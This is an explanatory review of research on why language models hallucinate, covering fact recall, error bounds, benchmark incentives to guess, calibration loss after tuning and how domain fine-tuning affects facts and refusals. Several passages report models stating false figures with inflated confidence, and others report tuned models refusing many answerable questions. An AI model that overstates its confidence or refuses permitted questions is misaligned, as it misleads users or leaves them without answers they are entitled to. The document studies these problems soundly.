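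For example, according to Wikipedia, the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model might complete this sentence correctly but fail to name the band when asked which band played its first gig there. Such a model has stored the fact but can't reliably recall it.

As models grew, the main problem shifted from facts they had not stored to stored facts they could not recall. The Gemma 3 family, from 2025, ranges from 1 to 27 billion parameters. In the smallest model, 85% of the facts were not stored and could not be worked out by reasoning either. In the largest, this share was 23%. Recall failures became more common with size, peaking at 40% of facts without step-by-step reasoning and 33% with it. Leading commercial models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they still could not recall about a quarter to a third.

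For very small models, most errors in this test came from missing facts, which reasoning can do little to fix. In the commercial models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, compared with 5% to 20% of those they had not stored.

Rare facts were harder to recall even when a model had stored them. Gemini 3 Pro, a commercial model from Google, had stored 99.5% of facts from the most popular Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least popular. Of the facts it had stored, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the rare ones. The difference in storage between popular and rare facts was much larger in Gemma 3 4B.

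The definitions make recall failures look more common than they would be for an ordinary user. A fact counts as stored if the model succeeds on one task, but as known only if it answers all four questions correctly. The reversed questions are often harder, and hardly anyone asks the equivalent for a national statistic, such as "Which country has an average working week of 31.9 hours?" However, the test left out facts that change over time, including yearly statistics, and used only Wikipedia, which probably appears repeatedly in training data. Small models may well have stored an even smaller share of official figures than of the facts tested.

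The method would also work for working hours. A tester could take an official article that is older than the model, cut it off just before the Dutch average, and let the model continue. The tester would then ask the same model for that year's figure without showing it the article. If the model completed the article correctly but answered the question wrongly, it would have a recall problem, and reasoning might help. If it failed both times, the figure is probably not stored. The tester would have to remove any sentence that reveals the number. They would also have to repeat the test for many countries, because a model that always writes a typical value will occasionally be right.

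## Why a model answers when it does not know

A model that has not stored the Dutch average could reply "I don't know", but models often give a figure instead. Kalai and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining makes some false statements unavoidable, and that later training doesn't remove them because most tests reward guessing and give no credit for abstaining.

### From judging statements to writing them

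The first part compares writing a valid statement with judging whether a given statement is valid. Writing is harder, because a model that writes only valid statements must in effect reject every false one it could have written.

Suppose that all plausible statements fall into a valid set V and a set of errors E, and that the training text contains no errors. Half of the judging test consists of valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in training text, and the other half of randomly chosen errors. A language model can take this test without further training. It counts as accepting a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

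err ≥ 2 × err_judge − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's own statements that are false, and err_judge is the share of the test that it misjudges. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of training text that these statements make up.

The proof treats the two kinds of misjudgement separately. A false statement that the model accepts has a probability above 1/|E| but a weight of only half of 1/|E| in the test, so it adds at least twice as much to the writing errors as to the judging errors. For true statements that the model rejects, the proof uses calibration. If δ is small, the model gives the rejected statements about as much total probability as they have in the training text. The true ones among them can account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability, since each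 has a probability of 1/|E| or less, so the rest must go to false statements.

A model that has learned nothing about someone's birthday might give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the true one, and misjudges exactly half of the test. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which is almost exactly how often this model would write a wrong date.

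The argument depends on δ being small after pretraining. Training penalises a model for giving low probability to real text. If δ were large, scaling the probabilities of all accepted statements up or down by one factor would reduce the penalty, and training should find such a simple improvement. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) found experimental support for a related form of calibration in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They drew 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models were well calibrated on trivia and on SimpleQA, and those with less than 1 billion parameters did about as well as large ones.

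### Facts that appear once

Some facts follow no pattern, so a model can't judge statements about them unless it has seen those facts in training. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues derive a bound from the singleton rate, the share of training statements whose fact appears only once in the text. The idea goes back to Alan Turing's method for estimating what a sample has missed. If 20% of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species seen only once, about 20% of future sightings will probably be of new species. Likewise, if 20% of the birthday statements in the training text give a birthday that appears only once, about 20% of birthday questions from the same source will probably be about people whose birthdays the text never gave.

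The full bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

err ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the singleton rate, N is the number of training statements and |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. With 100 million birthday statements, 20 million of them one-offs, this gives 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ, so a calibrated model would be wrong at least 18% of the time. With only 1,000 statements, the third term would exceed 2 and the bound would be useless.

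The bound can hold even if a model gets right every fact it has seen once. A learner that stored every training statement perfectly would do so, and its errors would come from facts it had never seen. Kalai and colleagues prove that a learner can come close to the bound. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) reports experiments that support the predicted relationship, using simple word-sequence models and examples placed in language models' prompts.

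For small models, this minimum is probably far below the real error rate. The models that Gu and colleagues trained got almost no biographies right even after training on each one thousands of times, so their singleton rate would have been zero. Models also often invent scholarly references, even though these usually appear in several places. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the paper, published in Nature, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest that this may be due to a poor model. Their example of a poor model predicts each word from the previous two. It can't determine whether "completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind", because the deciding word, "She" or "He", is too far back. If both are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it learns from.

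### What changes for national statistics

The general bound on errors assumes only that the training text contains no errors. The singleton bound also assumes that each correct answer is chosen at random from equally likely options, independently of the others. Birthdays nearly fit this assumption, but national statistics don't. The Dutch average was 32.1 hours in 2024 and 31.9 in 2025, so a model that has learned the first figure can make a good guess at the second.

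Suppose the model has also learned that the average rarely changes by more than 0.3 hours in a year, and gives equal probability to the seven values from 31.8 to 32.4. Its chance of giving the correct value, 31.9, is one in seven, so its error rate is 86%. But its answers will be off by only 0.23 hours on average, which is less than 1%. The theory treats 32.0 and 45 as equally wrong, a limitation that Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, so for ordered values the bound is a poor guide to how far off the answers will be.

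It can also overstate how often a model is wrong. Many countries have 100% access to electricity, so a model can state a country's figure correctly without having seen it. A model can guess closely only if it has learned something related. A model that has stored no Dutch figures may give 40 hours, as it would for any other country.

Statistics also break the assumption that a question has only one correct answer, since full-time workers and all workers have different official averages.

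### Why a right-or-wrong test favours a guess

The bounds apply to models that have just finished pretraining, and later training could in principle remove the errors. A program that looked up answers in a table, used a calculator for arithmetic, and answered "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. The second part of the argument is about why developers have not trained models to behave more like this.

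Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model's answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected scores are

guess: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

abstain: 0

A guess therefore scores better on average than "I don't know", which earns zero points, whenever p is above zero. Even the one-in-seven guess at the Dutch average earns 0.14 points on average.

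Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives some credit, but may still score an abstention below a fairly helpful answer that contains false statements. Google DeepMind reports Gemma 4's scores on MMLU-Pro, one of the nine.

In the Nature version, Kalai and colleagues show the effect with two commercial models from OpenAI. On SimpleQA, o4-mini got 20.6% of the questions right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini therefore ranks first by accuracy. With a prompt to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so the original ranking mostly reflected how often each model guessed.

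This shows that the incentive exists, but not how much of the guessing it causes. Developers use benchmark scores to choose between training methods and model versions. But these two models may differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of grading. GPT-5-mini abstains often, which shows that a developer can release a more cautious model despite the incentive.

### A penalty that makes abstaining worthwhile

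A test can remove the incentive by deducting L points for each wrong answer. The expected score of a guess is then

p − (1 − p) × L

An abstention still scores zero, so guessing pays only if p is greater than L / (1 + L). To make some confidence t the break-even point, the tester sets t = L / (1 + L) and solves for the penalty:

L = t / (1 − t)

The table shows the expected score of an answer at four levels of confidence. Where it is negative, abstaining is better.

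| Threshold t | Penalty L | 15% confident | 60% confident | 80% confident | 95% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.70 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.40 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −7.50 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

(The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2.)

Exams have long used such penalties, and so do some benchmarks for language models. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty, so that a model can adjust to it. They tried this with four large commercial models on SimpleQA. They also tested a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard lowered every model's score, including GPT-5's from 0.49 to 0.42. With a stated penalty of 1, it raised every score, including GPT-5's from 0.18 to 0.30.

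All four models abstained more often as the stated penalty rose, but not often enough. Without the safeguard, all of them scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering. The experiment did not include small open models, and users rarely state how costly a mistake would be.

For national statistics, the question must also state how close an answer has to be. Take the model that assigns equal probability to seven values for the Dutch average. The middle value, 32.1, has a 14% chance of being exactly right, so the model should abstain at a threshold of 0.5. If the test accepts any answer within 0.2 hours of the true value, 32.1 would be correct for five of the seven values, so the chance rises to 71% and the model should answer.

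### Whether small models can recognise their limits

In a blog post about the 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues reject the idea that only large models can avoid hallucinating. They point out that a small model that has learned no Māori can decline to answer a question in Māori, while a model that has learned some has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct. They add that calibration takes much less computation than accuracy.

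Very small base models were well calibrated in Nakkiran and colleagues' experiments, which fits this view. But a question about working hours is more like the case of a model that knows some Māori. A small model has usually learned what sentences about working hours look like and which numbers are common in them, so only the answer is unfamiliar. Calibration also doesn't make a model abstain by itself. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 20 figures may be perfectly calibrated, but the software will still draw one of them and show it to the user.

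### Two objections to the theory

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* that no model can avoid hallucination. Their main proof lists all possible models and all possible questions, then defines the true answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the true answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's, and so on, so every model is wrong at least once. They also cite problems that no computer program can solve in all cases, such as whether a given program will ever stop running.

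Kalai and colleagues reply to arguments of this kind that a model can abstain. The proof works only if "I don't know" counts as a hallucination whenever it is not the defined answer. It shows that no model can answer every question correctly, not that every model must state falsehoods. It also has little bearing on working hours, which fill a finite table that a small model has room to store. Mohsin and colleagues do agree that grading encourages guessing, and they list this among the causes of hallucination.

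Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, object to the incentive explanation. A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, must produce a next token. They argue that it has no internal representation of what it does and doesn't know, so better grading could only teach it to imitate abstention. As evidence, they cite their own system, which checks each answer against an external store of facts and blocks those that fail. It eliminated false answers in their tests.

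Having to produce a token doesn't prevent a model from abstaining, since "I don't know" is also made of tokens. The success of the external check doesn't settle the matter either, because that system can compare answers against the correct facts. The claim about internal representations is more interesting because researchers can test it.

### Inside the choice between answering and abstaining

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a signal of the kind that Ackermann and Emanuilov rule out. They studied ten instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, seven of them under 10 billion, from the Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3, Llama 3, Ministral 3 and Phi-4 families. They took questions from three datasets that include unanswerable ones. In two, the unanswerable questions came with a text that lacked the necessary information, and in the third they were general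 questions with no definite answer.

Before a model writes anything, it has already computed a score for every possible first token. Nguyen and colleagues sorted these tokens into those that begin an abstention, such as "Unsure", and all the others, and defined a margin:

margin = highest score of any answering token − highest score of any abstaining token

A positive margin means that the model leans towards answering. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25, which at a temperature of 1 makes the top answering token about 26 times as probable as the top abstaining one. The sign of the margin matched whether the models answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

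The margin did help distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions. In random pairs of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the answerable one had the higher margin 81% of the time on average. But the margin was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% in Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% in Gemma 3 4B. Within each family, the larger model generally separated the two kinds of question better, which counts against the idea that small models recognise their limits more easily.

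To find which parts of a model produce the margin, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable dial to each one. The parts were attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and the blocks that process each token's activations. They set the dials to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then added pressure to turn every dial up and, separately, to turn every dial down. The parts whose dials resisted the pressure formed the circuit, a median of 5.2% of all parts. Parts that promote answering tended to act in earlier layers than those that promote abstaining. They conclude that the late correction is often too weak to reverse the early push towards an answer.

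They tested this by amplifying parts of the circuit up to threefold. The table shows the average effect on the two kinds of mistake.

| Intervention | Answers to unanswerable questions | Abstentions on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Amplify abstention-promoting parts | 19.7% | 41.5% |
| Amplify answer-promoting parts | 41.8% | 21.0% |

Both interventions had the expected effect, so these parts influence the choice. But the two error rates add up to almost the same total in every row. Amplification makes a model more or less cautious without making it better at telling which questions it can answer.

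When the researchers switched off the abstention-promoting parts, 17.1% of decisions flipped from abstaining to answering and 7.8% flipped the other way. Switching off the answer-promoting parts also made models answer more, with 31.7% of decisions flipping to an answer and 3.4% to an abstention. The answer-promoting parts seem to also help distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions, so the two groups do not simply have opposite effects.

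Reading the circuit worked better than amplifying it. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small separate network to decide from the circuit's activity whether the model should answer. It was right 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin, and wrongful abstentions fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. Using the same number of parts from outside the circuit gave 69.4%, almost no improvement. The models therefore contained useful information about whether a question was answerable that their replies did not reflect, contrary to what Ackermann and Emanuilov claim.

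The study did not cover wrong answers to answerable questions, such as how long the Dutch working week is. A missing passage in a supplied text may leave a clearer trace than a missing figure in the parameters. To check whether the result applies to such questions, a tester could ask a small model for many countries' working hours and see whether the margin is lower when the model's figure is wrong.

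### What instruction tuning does to confidence

If grading encourages guessing, models should become more assertive in training after pretraining. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models on multiple-choice exam questions. It also tested the tuned versions with and without the chat template, the formatting that marks text as the user's or the model's. The results for the three small models follow, with confidence taken from token probabilities.

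| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned with template | ECE, base | ECE, tuned | ECE, tuned with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |

All three models became more accurate and much worse calibrated. Most of the damage came from the tuning, and the template added a little.

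Stated confidence also rises after tuning, often without any gain in accuracy. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) tested three pairs of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on three multiple-choice benchmarks. On easy science questions, Llama 3.1 8B got 82.2% right before and after tuning, but its average stated confidence rose from 49% to 90%. Calibration based on token probabilities worsened in all nine comparisons.

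The same results may explain why studies disagree about stated confidence. The tuned Llama model's average rating was 90% to 92% on all three benchmarks, although its accuracy ranged from 68% to 82%. It therefore looked better calibrated than the base model on the easy science questions, where the base model's ratings averaged 49% and were far too low, but worse on the hardest benchmark. Tuning seems to have replaced one nearly constant rating with a higher one, so the measured effect depends on how hard the questions are. Questions about national statistics are very hard. N-ATLaS got 15% right on *NaijaFacts*, and a model with that accuracy and an average rating of 91% would be overconfident by 76 percentage points.

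Tuning sometimes improves calibration. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026), which tested how well models sort users' requests into categories, found worse calibration in five of eight tuned models and better calibration in three. Qwen2.5 7B's ECE fell from 0.173 to 0.066, but its probability-based calibration worsened on all three of Proskurina and colleagues' benchmarks. The effect of tuning evidently depends on the task and on how confidence is measured.

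The type of tuning may also affect calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B (2023). The base version and one trained only to imitate example answers were better calibrated than a version further trained to favour the answers that people or other models prefer. They had predicted this because imitation uses the same training objective as pretraining, which penalises miscalibration, while preference training does not. But imitation can also harm calibration. In *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025), Dolly v2 7B (2023), a Pythia base model tuned on instruction data, had an expected calibration error of 0.36, compared with 0.13 for a Pythia model of the same size.

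The overconfidence depends partly on whether the answer is presented as the model's own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave tuned models the same answer either as their own earlier reply or as a suggestion from the user. Confidence ratings were on average 16 to 27 points higher, depending on how the researchers asked for them, when the answer was presented as the model's own. Attributing the answer to the user improved calibration without retraining. A person who doubts "40.5 hours" could open a new chat, offer the figure as their own guess and ask how likely it is to be correct. The rating would probably be less inflated, though nobody has tested this on national statistics.

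## What fine-tuning on a domain does to facts

Someone who needs better figures on working hours might use an existing model specialised in economics or train their own. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, can add facts and make stored ones easier to recall. It can also make the model less accurate on facts it had already learned, and change how often it outputs "I don't know".

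### Three kinds of adaptation

Continued pretraining trains a model further on predicting the next token, using more text from the domain. *WisdomInterrogatory (LuWen)* (2026) describes a Chinese legal model made by training a general model with 7 billion parameters on another 200 GB of text. Only 20% of it was legal text, and the rest was general text meant to preserve the model's other abilities. Such text may contain official figures, but a small model will probably retain only those that appear often.

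*Domain Adaptation of Foundation LLMs for e-Commerce* (2025) notes that mixing in general text only partly prevents forgetting. In *The Data Efficiency Frontier of Financial Foundation Models* (2025), by contrast, models with 1 and 3 billion parameters were trained on 400 million tokens of US company filings, and their prediction error on general text stayed the same. But that error is an average over all tokens, so a model could lose many rare facts without a visible change. Average prediction error can also miss differences in ability. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation* (2025), adding English to the Basque training text of Llama 2 13B did not improve its prediction of Basque, but it raised the model's accuracy on Basque tasks by more than 7 points.

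Instruction tuning on a domain trains the model on questions paired with finished answers, often only a few thousand of them. These examples teach both facts and behaviour. If every question about a statistic is answered with a figure, the model also learns to give a figure whether or not it has stored one. Including examples that answer "I don't know" can teach it to give that answer when it has no stored figure.

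Low-rank adapters are a cheap way to do either kind of training. They leave each original weight matrix W unchanged and train two thin matrices, B and A, whose product the model adds to it:

W′ = W + BA

A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix holds 16.8 million numbers. At a rank of 16, B is 4,096 × 16 and A is 16 × 4,096, so training adjusts only 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the total. Removing the adapter restores the original model with all its facts. But while the adapter is attached, it changes the output of the whole matrix, so training few weights does not guarantee that few facts are damaged.

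### Sorting facts by what the model already knew

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested whether learning new facts makes a model worse at old ones. Most later work builds on this experiment, which used PaLM 2-S, a now-obsolete commercial model from Google, and short questions generated from Wikidata, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation.

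They first had to find out which answers the model already knew. They asked each question with ten different prompts, each containing four randomly chosen worked examples. From each prompt they took the model's most probable answer and 16 random draws at a temperature of 0.5, for a total of 170 answers per question. They then sorted the facts into four groups:

- Highly known (24% of the facts): the most probable answer was right with all ten prompts.
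- Maybe known (23%): it was right with some prompts but not others.
- Weakly known (17%): it was never right, but at least one random draw was.
- Unknown (36%): none of the 170 answers was right.

The model may have stored some of the "unknown" facts, but fine-tuning could probably have made few of them retrievable, because the fine-tuned model never answered more than 3.2% of the unknown test questions correctly.

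Gekhman and colleagues then built tuning sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The test questions did not overlap with the tuning questions, so the model had to answer them from what it had learned in pretraining.

### Known facts lost as unknown ones were learned

Accuracy on separate questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. The unknown examples had done almost no harm by then, since deleting them from the tuning set barely changed the result. After 50 passes the model had learned every example, and accuracy was lower the more unknown examples the set contained.

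The damage is clearest in the runs that used only one group of facts. The table shows accuracy at the early peak and after 50 passes.

| Facts used for tuning | Highly known test facts, early | Highly known test facts, late | All test facts, early | All test facts, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 98.7% | 98.4% | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| Maybe known | 98.4% | 97.5% | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| Weakly known | 95.0% | 73.5% | 39.2% | 35.4% |
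| Unknown | 95.6% | 55.8% | 37.5% | 25.8% |

When the model learned only unknown facts, its error rate on facts it had reliably known rose from 4.4% to 44.2%. Long training alone can't explain this, because 50 passes over highly known facts did almost no damage.

Across all mixtures and training lengths, a simple formula fitted the results well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the number of known examples the model has learned, divided by the size of the tuning set, and U is the same ratio for unknown examples. If half of the set is unknown, learning all of that half lowers accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4 percentage points. In the run with this mixture, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the early peak to 38.8% at the end.

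The best tuning set contained "maybe known" facts rather than the most familiar ones. It raised accuracy on other maybe-known facts to 69.9%, compared with 60.1% after training on highly known facts. Fine-tuning can therefore help a model use what it has stored, which is probably the most useful effect it could have on national statistics that a model recalls only some of the time.

Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to the unknown examples with "I don't know". In the half-unknown set, the model then answered 58.7% of the test questions at the early peak and got 61.8% of those right. Across all questions, correct answers therefore fell from 43% to 36% and wrong ones from 57% to 22%. The hallucination rate dropped to about 35%, from 100% when the model never abstained. Longer training also no longer reduced accuracy on the answered questions.

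### Small models, and a dispute about the cause

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment on three small open models (Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B). They fine-tuned each on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested it on other highly known facts. The pattern was the same in all three. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, accuracy on the test facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts.

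The two studies explain the loss differently. Gekhman and colleagues thought the model was learning a habit of giving answers that its stored knowledge doesn't support. They had found that tuning on some types of question also harmed answers to types not in the tuning set. Kaplan and colleagues argue that new facts mainly interfere with stored facts about similar things.

To test this, the researchers taught the 1.5-billion-parameter model invented places and their countries. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes. A million realistic names lowered accuracy on known facts by 39 points, while random codes never lowered it by more than 4. The two kinds should have done equal harm if the model were only learning to guess, or if new facts were only using up limited space. With 10,000 places, the researchers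 also tried names that were partly code. Accuracy losses rose from 2.1 to 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points as the names' internal representations became more like those of real cities.

A simplified model of memory explains why. When training changes the answer for one subject, it pushes the answers for other subjects in proportion to how much their representations overlap. The risk of losing a stored fact rises with

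η × √(S / d) / m

where η is the learning rate (the size of each training step), d is the length of the representations, and m is the lead of the correct answer over its nearest rival. S adds up the squared overlaps between the stored fact's subject and the subjects of all new facts. A hundred new facts with an overlap of 0.7 give S = 100 × 0.49 = 49. With an overlap of 0.1, it would take 4,900 facts to reach the same value. The formula predicts which facts are more at risk, not how many a model will lose.

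If this is right, training a model on new Dutch figures could disturb what it has stored about Germany, because countries appear in similar sentences and probably have similar representations. But the experiment with invented places used only one type of fact. It also counted only errors on questions the model had previously answered correctly, so it can't rule out that tuning makes a model guess more on questions it never knew the answer to. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes another possible mechanism, citing evidence that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts. A model that has just learned "31.9 hours" might write it for other countries too.

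### Learning new facts with less forgetting

Kaplan and colleagues tried to separate learning the task from learning the facts. They trained only the attention layers of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, or only its feed-forward layers, which process each token's activations.

| What training changed | New facts learned | Test facts still correct |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
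| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All weights, known facts only | none in the set | 95.8% |

Training only the attention layers protected old facts because the model learned almost no new ones. This method suits a developer who wants to change the style of the answers, but not one who wants to add facts, such as a table of working hours.

For that purpose, self-distillation worked better. The researchers trained the model for one pass on known facts, froze a copy, and then penalised the model for moving its probabilities away from those of the copy:

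total loss = loss on the training answers + λ × distance from the copy's probabilities

With self-distillation at λ = 1, the model still learned nearly all the new facts, but its accuracy on known facts fell by only 2 points instead of about 15. Low-rank adapters did not offer this protection. At every rank tested, accuracy on known facts ended between 78% and 84%, close to the result of ordinary tuning and below the 91% reached with self-distillation.

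The effect was smaller on ordinary instruction data. After training on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction set, the same model answered 79.5% of a set of factual questions correctly, down from 82.0% before tuning. With self-distillation it got 85.2%, and with attention-only training 86.0%. Neither method has an obvious way to replace an old figure with a new one, which a yearly statistic requires. Keeping the model close to the copy could even make that replacement harder.

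### What the training answers teach about refusing

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) show the effect on willingness to answer more clearly in *Stick to What You Know*. They fine-tuned Qwen3 4B on crowd-written conversations, after testing the base model on the claims in the answers. For each claim, they generated five questions and drew two answers to each. A claim counted as known if at least two questions produced a matching answer and no more than two produced a contradiction. About 79% of the factual claims met this standard.

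They then built three versions of the data, varying the share of known claims in the answers. Every version had the same prompts and 302 refusal examples. They asked the resulting models for biographies of 500 people and had another model check each claim against Wikipedia.

| Known claims in the training answers | Refusals | Correct claims | Share of claims that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
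| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

The number of refusals in training was constant, so the difference must come from the other answers. A model trained on answers full of claims it could not have made itself apparently learns to produce such claims. Even half was enough to remove nearly all of its caution. The comparison is imperfect because the training answers with only known claims were also longer.

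As a remedy, Becker and colleagues removed unknown claims from the full dataset and replaced an answer with a refusal if too little was left. This raised the share of correct claims in the biographies from 36.0% to 56.2%, but their number fell by about half, from 5,061 to 2,561. Refusals rose from 4 to 252, nearly all of them about people for whom the ordinarily tuned model had made false claims.

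The gain in judgement was smaller on a test that mixes ordinary questions with questions about things that don't exist. The model refused 79.1% of the unanswerable questions, up from 50.7%. It also refused about 47% of the answerable ones, up from about 24%, judging by the published scores. Its accuracy at telling the two apart rose only from 63.3% to 65.9%, so most of the change was a greater tendency to refuse questions of either kind.

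Later training can also make a model more cautious. OLMo 3 7B's developers publish the model at each stage after pretraining. The model refused 9 of the 500 biographies after instruction tuning, 200 after preference training and 229 after reinforcement learning, and the share of correct claims rose from 30.7% to 51.8%. So training after pretraining does not always increase guessing, even though common benchmarks reward it.

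### Medical models against their own bases

Users choose between finished models, and a fair test of an adapted model compares it with the exact model its developers started from. Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, made this comparison for seven medical models, four of them small, on 13 sets of multiple-choice questions. They chose the best prompt for each model separately and counted a win or loss only if the difference was significant in a paired test. With three worked examples in the prompt, the medical models won 12.1% of the comparisons, tied 49.8% and lost 38.2%.

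An extended version, *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024), gives the rates for each model. The rates for the small models correspond to these counts.

| Medical model | Base model | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBioLLM-8B | Llama 3 8B | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| MediTron-7B | Llama 2 7B | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| BioMistral-7B | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 6 | 7 | 0 |
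| BioMedGPT-LM-7B | Llama 2 7B Chat | 0 | 1 | 12 |

That is 7 wins, 19 ties and 26 losses. Many losses seem to come from how the models answered rather than from missing knowledge. When the researchers restricted answers to the option letters, losses across all seven models fell from 38.2% to 14.7% of comparisons, while wins stayed near 11%. BioMedGPT-LM-7B often refused to answer or wrote irrelevant text, partly because its developers gave few details on how to prompt it. Adaptation can thus make a model worse at answering in the expected form while leaving most of its knowledge intact.

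Without worked examples, the medical models won only 9.4% of the comparisons. This rose to 70.5% when Jeong and colleagues chose the prompt to suit only the medical model and skipped the significance test. These shortcuts may have influenced earlier research, which *MedHallu* (2025) sums up as showing that fine-tuned models hallucinate less than general ones.

The medical text did have some benefit. Jeong and colleagues used low-rank adapters to train both models in each pair on a given test's questions. After this training, the medical models won 53.8% of the comparisons on medical knowledge and lost none, though the average gain was only 1.6 points. Models built on Llama 3 won less often than most of those built on Llama 2, perhaps because newer general models were already trained on much of the same medical literature.

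### When the base model matters more than the domain

An adapted model keeps the weaknesses of its base, and its developers may not rebuild it when a better base appears. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) reports the share of answers to medical questions that it labelled as hallucinations. The share was 44.6% for BioMistral-7B, 55.7% for MediTron-7B and 57.3% for PMC-LLaMA-7B, compared with 20.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, a general model. A user would have done better on these questions with Llama 3.1, which is newer than the three medical models and similar in size. The figures don't show that medical training caused hallucinations, because none of the three was built on Llama 3.1.

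Legal models follow the same pattern. In *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026), Wisdom-Interrogatory and DISC-LawLLM-7B scored 0.37 and 0.45 on a Chinese legal benchmark, far below most modern general models, which the paper attributes to their outdated base models. In finance, *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) tested how well models find errors in documents. DianJin-R1-7B did better than its base, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but its F1 score was only 15.81%. F1 combines the share of errors a model finds with the share of its flagged errors that are real.

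Adaptation can also make a model much worse than its base. The most extreme case is in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, where a finance-tuned model hallucinated far more often than its base on one test level.

### Where adaptation helped

*Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) found that MedGemma, a medical version of Google's Gemma 3, hallucinated significantly less than its base model in every category tested. MedGemma and another medical model, HuatuoGPT, still hallucinated at an average rate of 64%, compared with 67% for general models. In *THaLLE-ThaiLLM* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model for finance and Thai improved on Qwen3-8B by 5.7% on an international finance exam and by 40% on a Thai one. This difference suggests that adaptation helps most where the base model has seen little of the material.

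Older general models also had more to gain from continued pretraining. *Domain-Adaptive Continued Pre-Training of Small Language Models* (2025) cites FinPythia-6.9B, which gained an average of 8.3 points on financial tasks this way and kept its general abilities. Its base model, Pythia, was much weaker than current models of that size.

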